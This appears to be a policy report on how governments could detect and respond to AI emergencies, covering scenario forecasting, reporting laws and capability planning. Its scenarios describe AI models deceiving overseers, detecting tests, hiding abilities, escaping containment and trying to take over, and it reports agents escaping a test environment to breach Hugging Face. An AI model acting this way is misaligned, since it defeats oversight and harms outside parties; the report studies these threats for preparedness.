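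The accuracy of the predictions varied a good deal between measures. The forecasters expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. They predicted that OpenAI's annualised revenue would reach $18 billion, and it reached about $20 billion. The scenario gave its leading company a lead of three to nine months over its rivals, but the forecasters later thought the real lead was two months at most.

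In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), this would put AI's contribution five months *ahead* of the scenario. Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues all now think that an AI system able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

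The five-month figure covers one measure at one company, so it doesn't replace the overall grade of 75%. The evidence for it is also hard to check. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important data as commercially sensitive, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that progress is faster than people thought, but puts the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds from data on AI use by OpenAI and Google staff that AI handles much shorter tasks than *AI 2027* predicted. He says the gap is growing.

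Whether the scenario is ahead of or behind events therefore depends on what one measures and how one averages the results. The 65% figure is an average across categories of prediction. Averaging across individual predictions gives 75%, but 7 of the 15 concerned computing power, and averaging by category was meant to keep that subject from dominating. Progress on the length of coding tasks was slightly ahead of schedule compared with a corrected version of the forecast, but at two-thirds of the predicted pace compared with the original graph, which contained an error. The low grade for AI's effect on research speed came mainly from a revised estimate of where AI had started, as one author explained in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts.

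The authors disclosed these choices, which all seem defensible. But they were grading their own work, and a critic could have reached a different number with equally defensible choices.

A good grade for 2025 should raise confidence in the later chapters only to a limited extent. In the five-step example, if the first two steps come true, the probability of the whole story rises from 0.17 to 0.34 because only three steps remain, each still with a probability of 0.7. Similarly, AI companies' revenue in 2025 is poor evidence about which of the two endings is more likely. Some of the early predictions were also easy, and the authors admit that one passage was already true when they published it.

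The grading doesn't show whether *AI 2027* was better than other scenarios, since nobody graded the others on the same measures. A survey described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* offers a partial comparison, because it included questions meant to track the *AI 2027* view of the future. Its respondents also overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, predicting a top score of 88% by the end of 2025 when the actual figure was 81%. But they expected AI companies to earn only about half of what the companies actually earned.

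### How far can officials trust the forecasts?

Forecasters also make mistakes. Todd found that superforecasters, the people with the best records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated recent AI progress more than AI experts had. An official who used their estimates to temper her reaction to a frightening scenario might have worried too little. Convergence Analysis cites a study of a 2019 tournament on AI progress in which forecasters only narrowly beat chance, although other analysts thought forecasters did better on a different set of AI questions.

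Short-term questions at least reveal such errors within months. If forecasters give five events a 10% chance each and four of them happen, an official knows to trust their next estimates less. She can't learn this from an undated scenario or a forecast for 2050.

It is less clear that any of this leads to better decisions. Scoblic and Tetlock noted in 2020 that forecasters criticise scenario planning for its lack of consistent evidence of benefits. The closest thing to a controlled test comes from a forecasting tournament that Collins describes in *Better forecasting*. The organisers trained some forecasters in probability and others in developing scenarios, for less than an hour a year, and the training improved their forecasts. The scenario training included a reminder that the probabilities of all the options must add up to 100%, the rule that Tetlock's experts had broken. But the tournament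 measured only the accuracy of forecasts. A government wants to know whether a minister who has been through a scenario exercise prepares better than one who hasn't, and there is little evidence on that.

Good forecasts may also go unused. fp21's *Forecasting in Policymaking* cites a study of two government forecasting efforts, which found that policymakers had essentially ignored the results. One remedy is to agree on a response before the forecasts change. Page and colleagues point out that two officials may disagree about whether a scenario will happen and still agree on what to do if it does. They could decide now that the government will open talks with other countries about cutting off cloud customers if the forecast for question 1 passes 50%, and they could put a named official in charge of checking the forecast each month.

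## How can a scenario test whether a government would detect a threat?

A forecaster can warn an official that an AI model will probably copy itself next year, but someone still has to tell the official when it happens. Analysts can check whether anyone would do so by working through a scenario and asking, at each point, who knows what has happened and whom they would tell.

In July 2024, Wasil and colleagues used scenarios to examine whether US federal officials would hear of an AI emergency in time, recognise it and be able to act.

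### The five steps

They took each threat through the same steps:

1. Name a threat to national security from AI.
2. Describe a plausible situation in which it arises.
3. Work out how the government could learn of it.
4. Work out how the government could respond to it or prevent it.
5. Look for gaps in the answers.

A scenario that tests detection has to include the facts that determine whether a warning gets out. In their longest scenario, Wasil and colleagues describe what the AI can do, what the developer's managers and staff believe, how the public feels about AI, and which AI threats officials already take seriously. An analyst has to include the last of these because an official who has never thought about a threat may not recognise a report of it.

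The scenarios rest on five assumptions. AI could speed up AI research, dangerous abilities could appear along with useful ones, the most powerful systems could pursue goals, developers could fail to control what those goals are, and the systems' abilities could improve faster than methods of controlling them. Wasil and colleagues don't estimate how likely these assumptions are to hold. They argue that many leading researchers find them plausible, and that this is reason enough to prepare.

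### Three emergencies

In the *research scenario*, an AI company's previous model made its research two to three times faster, and early estimates suggest that the new one makes it ten times faster. Tests show that the new model is nearly able to deceive its overseers and break out of the software that contains it. It can also tell when it is being tested, so the results may be unreliable. The safety team asks for a slowdown, but the managers refuse because they fear that a less careful company would catch up. Within days or months, the system is far more intelligent than any human scientist. By then, earlier versions of it have designed most of the security meant to contain it, and it tries to take over.

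Wasil and colleagues admit that their particular takeover story is quite unlikely. But their test of detection uses only the opening of the story, because they think the best time to intervene is before research accelerates out of control. The ending could therefore be wrong without affecting the result. Once officials had a warning, Wasil and colleagues would want them to halt the system's development, secure its weights and bring together AI and security experts, all within 48 hours. They speculate that the government might later nationalise such research and seek a treaty with China.

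In the *theft scenario*, a company has a similar model but decides to pause because its safeguards aren't ready. A foreign state steals the weights, probably with help from an insider, and uses the model to build more powerful ones. The state might lose control of them or use them to attack other countries. Wasil and colleagues would try to prevent the theft by requiring stronger security, disrupting the attacker's operations, or moving the most dangerous research into a secure national laboratory.

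In the *weapons scenario*, a company plans to publish a model's weights. Its tests have shown that the model could help people make biological weapons, so engineers add safeguards. Some of its scientists doubt that these will hold, but the managers side with those who think they will. A few months after release, someone finds a cheap way around them. Wasil and colleagues suggest oversight before publication, in which the government could forbid the release of certain models or require the developer to show that the risk is acceptably low.

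### Six ways a warning could arrive

The table shows the detection channels that Wasil and colleagues list for each scenario. A dash means that they don't list the channel.

| Channel | Research scenario | Theft scenario | Weapons scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee interviews | Officials talk regularly, perhaps monthly, to researchers at the top three to five developers | – | Employees describe their doubts about the safeguards |
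| Model evaluations | Government testers find high scores on AI research, autonomy or hacking, if companies give them access | – | – |
| Company reports | Developers disclose their plans, security measures and test results | – | – |
| Whistleblowers | A worried employee contacts officials | – | A worried employee calls a hotline |
| Open sources | Analysts watch forums and newsletters, and look for sudden large purchases of AI hardware | Public information points to a planned theft | – |
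| Intelligence | – | Agencies intercept communications showing that a foreign state knows of the model and wants it | – |

No channel appears in every column. A government that depended on talking to employees would have little protection against theft, and one that depended on its spies could miss the other two emergencies.

Some of the dashes in the table seem to be oversights. In the theft scenario, an insider helps the thief, so a colleague might notice the insider copying files and call a hotline. The American and British AI safety institutes together have about 70 scientists working on dangers like the one in the weapons scenario, yet Wasil and colleagues don't list government testing as a way to detect it. An analyst who fills in a table like this has to explain each empty cell, and may find a detection channel that the scenario left out.

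### Following one warning

Suppose a researcher in the research scenario notices that the new model is making her team's work ten times faster. Her warning has to get through seven points before anyone acts on it, and it can be lost at each of them:

1. She has to see the speed as a danger. It is what her company hoped for, and most of her colleagues expect to solve safety problems by trial and error as they go.
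2. She tells the safety team, which raises the matter with the managers. They decide to carry on. The company has now considered the warning, and nobody outside has heard it.
3. She thinks about telling the government but doesn't know whom to contact or whether anyone would take her seriously. She may have signed a confidentiality agreement. Ordinary whistleblower protections are mainly for people who report illegal acts, and her company may not have broken any law.
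4. She calls one of the government's existing lines, such as the FBI's centre for internet crime. The operator has no training in AI emergencies and can't see what crime she is reporting.
5. A staff member reads the operator's note and is worried, but no office is clearly responsible.
6. A senior official hears about it. He knows that some people expect AI to improve itself very quickly, but he spends his time on China and on criminals who misuse AI, and he has more urgent things to do.
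7. The warning reaches the president's advisers. They have no plan, and they have to find a legal power to stop a private company's research while the model is still improving.

The government has detected the threat only if the call at point 4 gets through. Points 5 and 6 are escalation, and point 7 is response.

Adding more channels helps only with the early points. Suppose the researcher has a 40% chance of getting her warning to an official, and government testers have an independent 40% chance of finding the same problem. At least one warning arrives 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). But suppose there is also a 50% chance that the senior official would fail to see the danger, whoever reported it. A warning then reaches the president's advisers only 32% of the time, and no number of additional channels could raise that above 50%.

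Wasil and colleagues recommend measures for both kinds of failure. To improve detection, they want regular interviews, a hotline whose staff know about AI, and government auditors inside the companies, like the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. To improve escalation, they want briefings for officials and an AI emergency office that can alert the president's advisers directly. They also want written plans that state which capabilities would trigger a response and include flowcharts and contact details for people at AI companies and computing providers. Such a plan would have helped the security team in the self-copying story, who had to search for a number to call.

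### What did companies have to report?

The researcher wouldn't need to call anyone if her company had to report what she saw. When Wasil and colleagues wrote, President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of powerful models to tell the government about their development plans and security measures, who held the weights, and the results of any safety tests.

Their central finding was that a developer didn't have to tell the government about a dangerous capability it noticed during development rather than through a formal safety test. The researcher's discovery is an example, since she learned about the model's ability from how quickly her own work was going. The order also didn't require companies to run safety tests, so a company that tested less would have had less to report. Even a company that did alert the government might not have had to take any immediate action.

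The gap becomes obvious when an analyst asks how the person in the scenario learned what she knows. It is easy to miss when reading the order, because a duty to report test results sounds as if it covers dangerous capabilities.

But people can find such problems without a full scenario. A month earlier, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues had asked in *Message Incoming* (2024) whether a lab that discovered a new dangerous capability would tell the world, notify the government in confidence, or "quietly patch it up before release". They proposed a voluntary national reporting hub. The scenario made their question more precise by showing that a company's legal duty could depend on how it made the discovery.

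### The channels at the end of 2026

President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, ending even this limited duty. In June 2026 he signed Executive Order 14409, which directs agencies to protect federal systems against AI-enabled threats and work with companies on AI security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) explains that developers may ask the government to assess whether a model meets a classified threshold for hacking ability. They may also give the government up to 30 days to review a model before release. Participation is voluntary. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, notes that the order imposes no new mandatory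 regulations.

The voluntary review could catch a model that is good at hacking and about to go on sale. It would be little help to the researcher, who is worried about the speed of research and whose model is already in use inside the company.

Model evaluations also depend on companies' consent. Wasil and colleagues expected the US AI Safety Institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, to run many of the tests. They warned that companies might not let government testers examine the models used internally, with the safeguards removed, and the voluntary review does not require companies to allow this.

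#### State laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers to report "critical safety incidents". Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that the three laws define the term identically and that three of its four categories require actual harm. The required harm ranges from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

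Here is how these laws would apply to the three scenarios:

- *Research:* When the researcher notices the tenfold speed-up, nobody has been hurt and the model hasn't deceived anyone as far as she knows. The company has no incident to report.
- *Theft:* The company doesn't have to report the stolen weights unless the theft leads to injury or worse. Arnold and Llerena would change this, so that companies had to report model theft and loss of control even if they did no harm.
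- *Weapons:* The company doesn't have to report that someone has found a way around the safeguards. It has to report only after people have been harmed.

The gap that Wasil and colleagues found in 2024 was therefore still open. A real case followed in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated computing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed its role voluntarily, and Arnold and Llerena conclude that it arguably had no legal duty to do so.

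The breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so only the deception category could apply. It isn't clear that the agents deceived OpenAI, since they may have just used every means available to complete their task. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills at the time, but it hadn't designed the test to provoke an attack on a real company. It would be hardest to establish that the breach showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena object that a company would often need a full investigation to settle such questions, although a report is meant to start one.

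The reporting deadlines may also be too long. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. In the research scenario, the system could overtake human scientists in a few days. The first report might also contain little, since Arnold and Llerena say existing laws require little more than the date and a brief summary.

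Another part of SB 53 comes closer to covering the researcher's discovery. Usually every three months, large developers must send California summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. If the company's assessment mentioned the speed-up, a state official could read about it. But Arnold and Llerena note that some state laws restrict what states can do with such information, so it might never reach the federal officials who handle national security.

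In July 2026, Senator Mark Warner introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a bill to improve how the government tracks and processes AI security and safety incidents.

#### Europe

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office. The 2026 amendments postponed separate duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models goes further than the American state laws by including a model's copying of its own weights among the serious security breaches that companies should report within five days. It is less clear how much the European rules cover unreleased models.

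Arnold and Llerena mention that the Act lets European authorities share confidential information with other countries under an agreement. If the United States signed one, American officials might learn from those authorities about an incident at an American company.

#### Employees, evaluators and outsiders

SB 53 protects some whistleblowers, mainly employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A member of the safety team would probably qualify, but the researcher who noticed first might not.

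Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. These evaluators would resemble the auditors that Wasil and colleagues proposed, except that those auditors would work for the government. An evaluator from a private organisation could see the tenfold speed-up, discuss it with the managers and still be unable to tell any government official. Companies can also restrict what evaluators publish, as Anthropic did with METR.

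In February 2026, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience announced a prototype "Loss of Control Observatory" to detect and analyse worrying real-world autonomous behaviour by AI systems, using open sources. Outsiders have little chance of judging how well intelligence agencies detect threats, because the agencies keep their successes and failures secret.

The table also omits the victim, a channel that turned out to matter. According to Fortune (2026), someone had already reported the Hugging Face breach to the FBI by the time OpenAI realised that its agent had left the test area.

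### Three proposals

Three research organisations published plans in 2025 that would change what happens to a warning like the researcher's.

Apollo Research's *Capturing and Countering Threats to National Security* (2025) focuses on what companies should report. Before deploying a powerful system, a developer would write a *national security case*, a structured argument that the system doesn't threaten national security. Any event that weakens a claim in that argument would count as an incident, and the developer would have 24 hours to report it to a government agency, which could coordinate an emergency response across departments. Afterwards the agency could investigate, demand access to the system and order changes to the company's safety procedures. Apollo Research points to similar arrangements in American nuclear power, aviation and high-risk biology.

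Under this definition, an incident doesn't have to involve injury or deception, or be discovered through a formal test. If the company had claimed that its model could make research at most three times faster, the tenfold speed-up would be an incident as soon as the researcher noticed it. But this depends on someone having thought to make that claim. If the case covered only hacking and weapons, the discovery would not weaken it.

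Timing is another difficulty. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025), which sets out the plan in full, requires the developer to write the case before deployment. The researcher's model is still inside the company, so the rule would help her only if "deployment" included internal use.

Apollo Research also wants to avoid flooding the government with false alarms. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 reports a year, two of which describe real emergencies, and its staff pass on 90% of the real ones and 5% of the others. Senior officials then get about 52 warnings a year, of which about two are real, and could easily start to ignore the warnings. A broader definition of an incident improves detection, but it can make escalation harder unless the agency has enough skilled staff to sort the reports.

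A September 2025 report from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience concentrates on what the British government could do once it knew of a threat. The report includes 34 proposals, according to TIME. The centre wants ministers to have emergency powers to obtain information from AI companies, direct what they do and restrict access to their models. Tommy Shaffer Shane, who wrote the report, told TIME that without new powers officials might pull levers and find "they're not really attached to anything". He presents preparedness as a way of coping when governments haven't managed to keep dangerous models off the market.

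The centre also wants companies to report serious incidents and take part in regular tests of the country's readiness, according to a law firm's summary, Gevao's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*. This would help with the last point on the researcher's list, where advisers have no plan and no clear legal power, but less with the earlier ones, because a sudden increase in research speed may not count as a serious incident. And although a British minister might be able to cut off access to the model in Britain, she couldn't easily stop research at a company in California.

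The third plan, from RAND, deals most directly with escalation. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no consensus on which capabilities could lead to loss of control or what the best warning signs would be, and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. They recommend a shared definition of loss of control with criteria for detecting it, established routes for employees to disclose concerns, and clear escalation procedures that companies practise regularly. They also suggest that governments consider making incident reports mandatory.

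With an agreed threshold, the staff member in the researcher's story could point to a rule instead of persuading a busy superior that fast research is dangerous. But officials would first have to agree on a number, and Somani and colleagues found that experts don't yet agree on what to measure.

The plans complement each other fairly well. Apollo Research's rule would bring the warning into government, RAND's threshold would escalate it, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's powers would let someone act on it. A government that adopted only one of them would still lose the warning at another stage.

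### How much does the test prove?

The method reveals much more about each threat than a threat list does, but it still has to start with a threat from such a list, so it can't find a danger that nobody has thought of. Besides their three main scenarios, Wasil and colleagues sketch five others: AI that automates military research, AI that automates intelligence work, two kinds of war between great powers, and a coup by an AI company. None of the eight is about an agent that breaks into another company during a test.

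Three hand-picked scenarios also show little about how well a government would detect threats in general. Wasil and colleagues describe their scenarios as illustrative and don't claim to cover every way a threat could develop. Analysts would have to compare the capabilities required in many more scenarios to find out which gaps matter most.

The choice of scenario also affects the recommendations. The research and weapons scenarios both include employees who see the danger and worry about it, which makes interviews and hotlines look valuable. If the model instead hid its abilities from everyone, or if all the employees were delighted with it, officials could interview the whole staff every month and learn nothing. Evidence from hardware purchases or tests by outsiders would then matter more. An analyst can check for this problem by removing the helpful character from each scenario and seeing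 which ways of detecting the threat still work.

Wasil and colleagues also assessed the gaps by reasoning about them, without observing any officials try to pass on a warning. They recommend drills and wargames for future work.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises run by RAND, in which a total of 50 people played members of the committee that advises the president on national security. About a third were current or former officials, and the rest were analysts at RAND and elsewhere. When the scenario begins, a huge cyberattack has hit vehicles, robots, and water and power systems, 26 people in Los Angeles are dead, and nobody knows who did it. A week later in the scenario, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

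The players' preferred response depended on who was responsible. They wanted to prepare for conflict around Taiwan if China had attacked, to include China in an international coalition if terrorists had, and to work quickly with China to lock down networks if a rogue AI had. They couldn't do all of these at once, so they asked for a way to trace AI attacks quickly. They also looked for steps that would help regardless of who had attacked, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

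The players knew that people had died but not that an AI was responsible, whereas the researcher in the other story knows that the problem is an AI model and which company built it. A government can hear about an emergency within minutes and still not understand what kind it is, and in this case it might prepare for war with a country whose help it needs.

But the exercise tested only the response, because it began after the deaths, with the committee already assembled. Smith and colleagues designed it to find out what officials would need in a crisis, and it did that well.

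Testing detection would require a drill that starts much earlier, with someone outside government. An employee at an AI company could agree to call a real hotline with a scripted warning, and the operator would not know it was a drill. The organisers would record who handled the warning, what each person thought it meant and how long it took to reach a named senior official. Some calls would describe a sudden speed-up in research and others a suspected theft. The organisers would also include false alarms that a good operator should stop. One senior official would have to know about the drill, to prevent anyone from shutting down a real company.

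Ten such calls would be too few to measure the success rate precisely. If eight got through, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. But the organisers would know where the other two had stopped, and officials could fix the problems there before the next drill.

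## How do the results of many scenarios become priorities for government?

A scenario exercise usually leaves officials with a list of things they lack. For the self-copying model alone, they needed a hotline, a legal power and an agreement with a foreign government. Other AI emergencies would also require laboratories, inspectors and emergency generators. No government can pay for all of this, so someone has to combine the lists and decide what comes first.

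### Planning around capabilities

Military planners already had a method for turning the results of many scenarios into priorities, called *capabilities-based planning*. In the RAND study *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation* (2002), Davis defines it as planning under uncertainty for abilities that suit a wide range of challenges, within a budget that forces planners to choose. The US Department of Defense used to base much of its high-level planning on individual detailed scenarios, such as a North Korean invasion of the South, but a force that does well in one such war may fail in another that starts with less warning.

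Despite its name, planners who use the method still think about threats. The National Academies' *Naval Analytical Capabilities* (2005) faults the older approach more for relying on single scenarios than for using threats.

Davis starts with a list of plausible conflicts, from a Chinese attack on Taiwan to American raids on drug lords. He thinks the list by itself is of little use except to broaden the imagination. He then picks out a few difficult missions that matter in many of the conflicts, such as stopping an invading army quickly. Analysts test the forces for each mission under widely varying circumstances.

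In one of his examples, the defenders try to stop an army within 100 kilometres using only aircraft and missiles. The result depends on how fast the army moves, how many of its armoured vehicles must be destroyed before it halts, and how long its air defences keep the defenders' aircraft away. It also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are in place on the first day and how many vehicles each can destroy. The defenders succeed only when several of these factors are favourable at once. A planner who tested only one combination could have concluded that the forces were adequate or that they were hopeless.

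The last step is to consider cost. Davis illustrates it with invented scores, in which existing forces get 5 out of 10. A large package of command and surveillance equipment raises the score to 7.0 for $2 billion, while a permanent joint headquarters raises it to 6.8 for $250 million. The headquarters therefore provides 90% of the improvement for an eighth of the price.

### The fifteen American scenarios

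After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US government applied this kind of planning to emergencies at home. GAO (2005), the audit office of Congress, describes the process. The Homeland Security Council, a White House body, wrote 15 *National Planning Scenarios*. The Department of Homeland Security listed the tasks each scenario would require and merged them into one list of more than 1,600. It picked out about 300 critical tasks, then identified the 36 capabilities needed to perform them, which formed the *Target Capabilities List*. One of the 36 was the ability to get preventive medicine to everyone exposed to a disease in time to save them.

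Twelve of the 15 scenarios were terrorist attacks, and the others were an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic. The council left out floods, the country's most frequent natural disaster, because it thought responders already had well-tested ways of dealing with common disasters. It also did not rank the scenarios by likelihood, because officials considered the odds of terrorist attacks too uncertain.

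Mengesha and colleagues write that the emphasis on terrorism skewed the list of capabilities, but GAO's evidence suggests that it did so less than one might expect. Thirty of the 36 capabilities applied to every type of emergency, and the department estimated that responders would have to perform about 80% of the tasks whatever the scenario. Firefighters at an explosion, for example, need a command post and a cordon whether the cause was a bomb or a gas leak.

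The bias probably mattered more when officials decided how much of each capability to buy and practise. State officials told GAO that federal grants concentrated too heavily on terrorism. GAO couldn't see how the department would decide which gaps to close first, because the council had chosen the scenarios without regard to their relative risk. According to PBS (2006), only two of more than 200 homeland security exercises listed in 2004 were hurricane drills. A preoccupation with terrorism probably produced both this imbalance and the bias in the scenarios. The scenarios themselves may not have caused the imbalance, since the department was still working on the capabilities list in 2005.

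Mengesha and colleagues also complain that this fixed set of scenarios went on shaping the list long after the threats had changed, but their source is the 2007 edition of the list, which can't show what happened later. The government did eventually change its method. A 2011 presidential directive required it to carry out a national risk assessment to help decide where it needed capabilities, according to the PPD-8 Implementation Team's *Strategic National-level Risk Assessment (SNRA)*. For a 2019 national assessment, FEMA (2020) drew up a preliminary list of 59 threats and hazards and worked with experts to choose the nine scenarios, both natural and human-caused, that would most challenge the country. It then measured all nine against 29 standard impacts. PolicyRisk's *Title 6, §745* summarises the current law, which lets FEMA's head revise and replace the scenarios and calls for as few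 as will cover all hazards.

### A library of AI emergencies

Mengesha and colleagues published their plan for applying the method to AI in August 2026. They decided in advance how their scenarios should differ, to avoid a lopsided set like the American one. They chose four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological harm and AI-enabled cyber attacks. For each class they asked three questions, each with two possible answers.

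| Class | First question | Second question | Third question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Do few or many people have the capability? | Is the harm tangible or intangible? | Has AI begun to improve itself repeatedly? |
| Concentration of power | Does anyone intend the outcome? | Is the user authorised to use AI this way? | Does the AI act alone, or does a person approve? |
| AI and biology | Does anyone intend the outcome? | Is the user authorised to use AI this way? | Do few or many people have the capability? |
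| AI and cyber | Does anyone intend the outcome? | Do few or many people have the capability? | Does the AI act alone, or does a person approve? |

Three questions with two possible answers each give eight combinations per class. The grid makes planners consider cases they might otherwise overlook. For example, Wasil and colleagues' scenarios don't include an AI agent that breaks into another company during a test. The grid has a place for this case under cyber attacks, in the combination where nobody intends the outcome, few people have the capability and the AI acts alone.

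Four classes of eight scenarios should give 32, but the full matrix has 28. Mengesha and colleagues don't explain the difference, and one of their figures shows 29. They took every scenario from published sources, so they most likely found nothing suitable for some combinations. A few of these combinations are hard to imagine, such as one in which a person approves an AI's actions without authority and someone gains dangerous power that nobody intended them to have. A planner would still want to know which combinations are empty, because each could be impossible or a danger that nobody has written about.

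When several published scenarios fitted the same combination, Mengesha and colleagues chose the most severe, so the library is more useful for catastrophes than for ordinary trouble. They compared it with the five British worlds for 2030 and found that every scenario could occur in at least two of them. This is a fairly weak test, and they acknowledge that most of the scenarios suit the superhuman AI of Take-Off better than the limited AI of Slow Burn, so a minister who expects slow progress would have less reason to follow the results.

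### Rating a capability

Mengesha and colleagues describe each government capability as a *function* applied to a *target*. For example, one way to apply the function "contain" to the target "computing power" is to order a data centre to cut off a customer. They collected 65 such pairs.

Raters take one capability and one scenario at a time. They answer three yes-or-no questions, which Mengesha and colleagues call gates:

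- *Applicable:* Does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- *Deployable:* Could a competent government improvise it in time, without having prepared for it?
- *Necessary:* Would the response fail without it because nothing else could take its place?

They also give two scores from 1 to 3:

- *Effectiveness (E):* A score of 1 means that the capability makes no noticeable difference, 2 that it partly helps, and 3 that it changes the course of the crisis.
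- *Externalities (X):* This is the harm that the measure itself does. A score of 1 means that it costs only money and effort, 2 that it does significant harm, and 3 that the harm is severe. Harm is severe if it lasts for years after the measure ends, or falls on people who were in little danger from the emergency.

If a capability isn't applicable, raters leave the other answers blank.

The scores depend on when the government acts, so raters divide the scenario into moments and look for the first one when the need exists, a well-meaning government would know about it and agree to act, and the measure can reach its target. In the self-copying story, the need for a cut-off arises by Friday morning, but officials can't act before Monday's phone call. If the copy has moved by then, the cut-off should get a low score for effectiveness.

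Raters also assume that the capabilities a measure relies on are missing and that the capabilities needed to follow up on it are in place. They therefore rate the cut-off as if there were no early warning system, and a hotline as if someone could always act on the calls. This keeps the ratings consistent, but it can make a hotline look more useful than it is.

### Choosing a rule

To decide from the finished ratings what to buy first, the government needs a rule that reflects its priorities. It counts the scenarios in which each capability satisfies the rule and ranks the capabilities by that count. Mengesha and colleagues tried five rules.

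| Rule | A scenario counts if |
|---|---|
| No-regret | The capability is applicable, E is at least 2 and X is at most 2 |
| Decisive-only | E is 3 and X is at most 2 |
| Do-no-harm | E is at least 2 and X is 1 |
| Load-bearing | The capability is necessary and E is at least 2 |
| Worst-case | The capability is necessary, E is at least 2 and the scenario threatens human survival |

"No-regret" here means that a capability helps without doing severe harm. It doesn't involve calculating regret, unlike the earlier example about choosing between two measures.

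An invented case shows how much the choice of rule can matter. A government is comparing a coordination unit, which brings the right agencies together, with a power to cut off computing, and it rates both in four scenarios.

| Scenario | Coordination unit | Computing cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| A model copies itself to rented computers | E = 2, X = 1 | E = 3, X = 2 |
| Criminals attack hospitals with AI on rented computers | E = 2, X = 1 | E = 3, X = 2 |
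| A group plans a biological attack with a model on its own laptop | E = 2, X = 1 | Not applicable |
| A faulty update disables AI systems nationwide | E = 2, X = 1 | Not applicable |
| **No-regret score** | **4** | **2** |
| **Decisive-only score** | **0** | **2** |

With the same ratings, the coordination unit beats the cut-off by 4 to 2 under the no-regret rule but loses to it by 2 to 0 under the decisive-only rule. A minister who wants some help in every emergency should start with the unit, and one who fears that partial help won't be enough should start with the cut-off.

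The ranking can also change because raters disagree. Suppose one rater points out that the criminals' rented computers are in a data centre that also runs ambulance dispatch, and that the government can only shut down the whole building. The cut-off's X in that scenario rises to 3, and the cut-off now scores 1 under both rules. If the raters also decide that the coordination unit would change the course of two of the four crises, the unit ranks first under both rules. Each of these changes moves a score by only one step on a three-point scale.

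None of the five rules includes price. A unit that costs £1 million and one that costs £1 billion would both get an X of 1 if neither harmed anyone. Mengesha and colleagues accept that their method produces a ranking rather than a budget, so a government would still have to do the last part of Davis's analysis and compare what each capability adds with what it costs.

### What the pilot found

The research team ran out of working hours after rating 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. A full matrix of 65 capabilities and 28 scenarios has 1,820 pairs, and several experts would need to rate many of them. Mengesha and colleagues also tried using language models as raters, but say someone would first have to check the models' ratings against expert judgment.

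In the pilot, mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries were the leading capabilities under most of the rules. As in the invented case, the decisive-only rule reversed the order. Containing AI systems already in use came first, meeting that rule in 32% of scenarios, or about nine of the 28. Mobilising institutions met it in only 4%, or about one.

Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if most rules keep giving similar rankings, a government could act before it has settled on a strategy. But some of the agreement comes from how they wrote the rules. Four of the five require an E of at least 2, and every scenario that counts under do-no-harm also counts under no-regret. The one rule with a stricter test of effectiveness produced a noticeably different ranking.

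They judged that 12 of the 13 capabilities would need preparation. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was largest for loss of control, at 62%, and concentration of power, at 57%. It was 38% for biological threats and 36% for cyber attacks, probably because existing health and security agencies could do some of the work.

Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them. If a government works down a ranking and buys only the top five, its response to such an emergency may still fail. Planners should therefore also look for the smallest set of capabilities that would be enough for at least one kind of emergency. Coordination appeared repeatedly in these smallest sets, which is a good reason to begin there. Mengesha and colleagues add that two useful steps would cost little: choosing a lead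 institution for each type of crisis, and checking which companies and foreign regulators would take part in a response.

The pilot's numbers are presented as illustrative, with no claim that its scenarios or ratings are representative. The method also identifies only what governments would need. A particular country might already have a good cut-off power, or might lack even the ordinary competence that the ratings assume. Finding out would require an audit of that country's agencies, laws and equipment.

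### Hurricane Pam

Even when officials know what is missing, they may not obtain it in time. In July 2004, more than 300 people met in Louisiana to plan for an imaginary storm called Hurricane Pam. Senate investigators tell the history of this exercise in *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of their report on Hurricane Katrina, which struck in August 2005.

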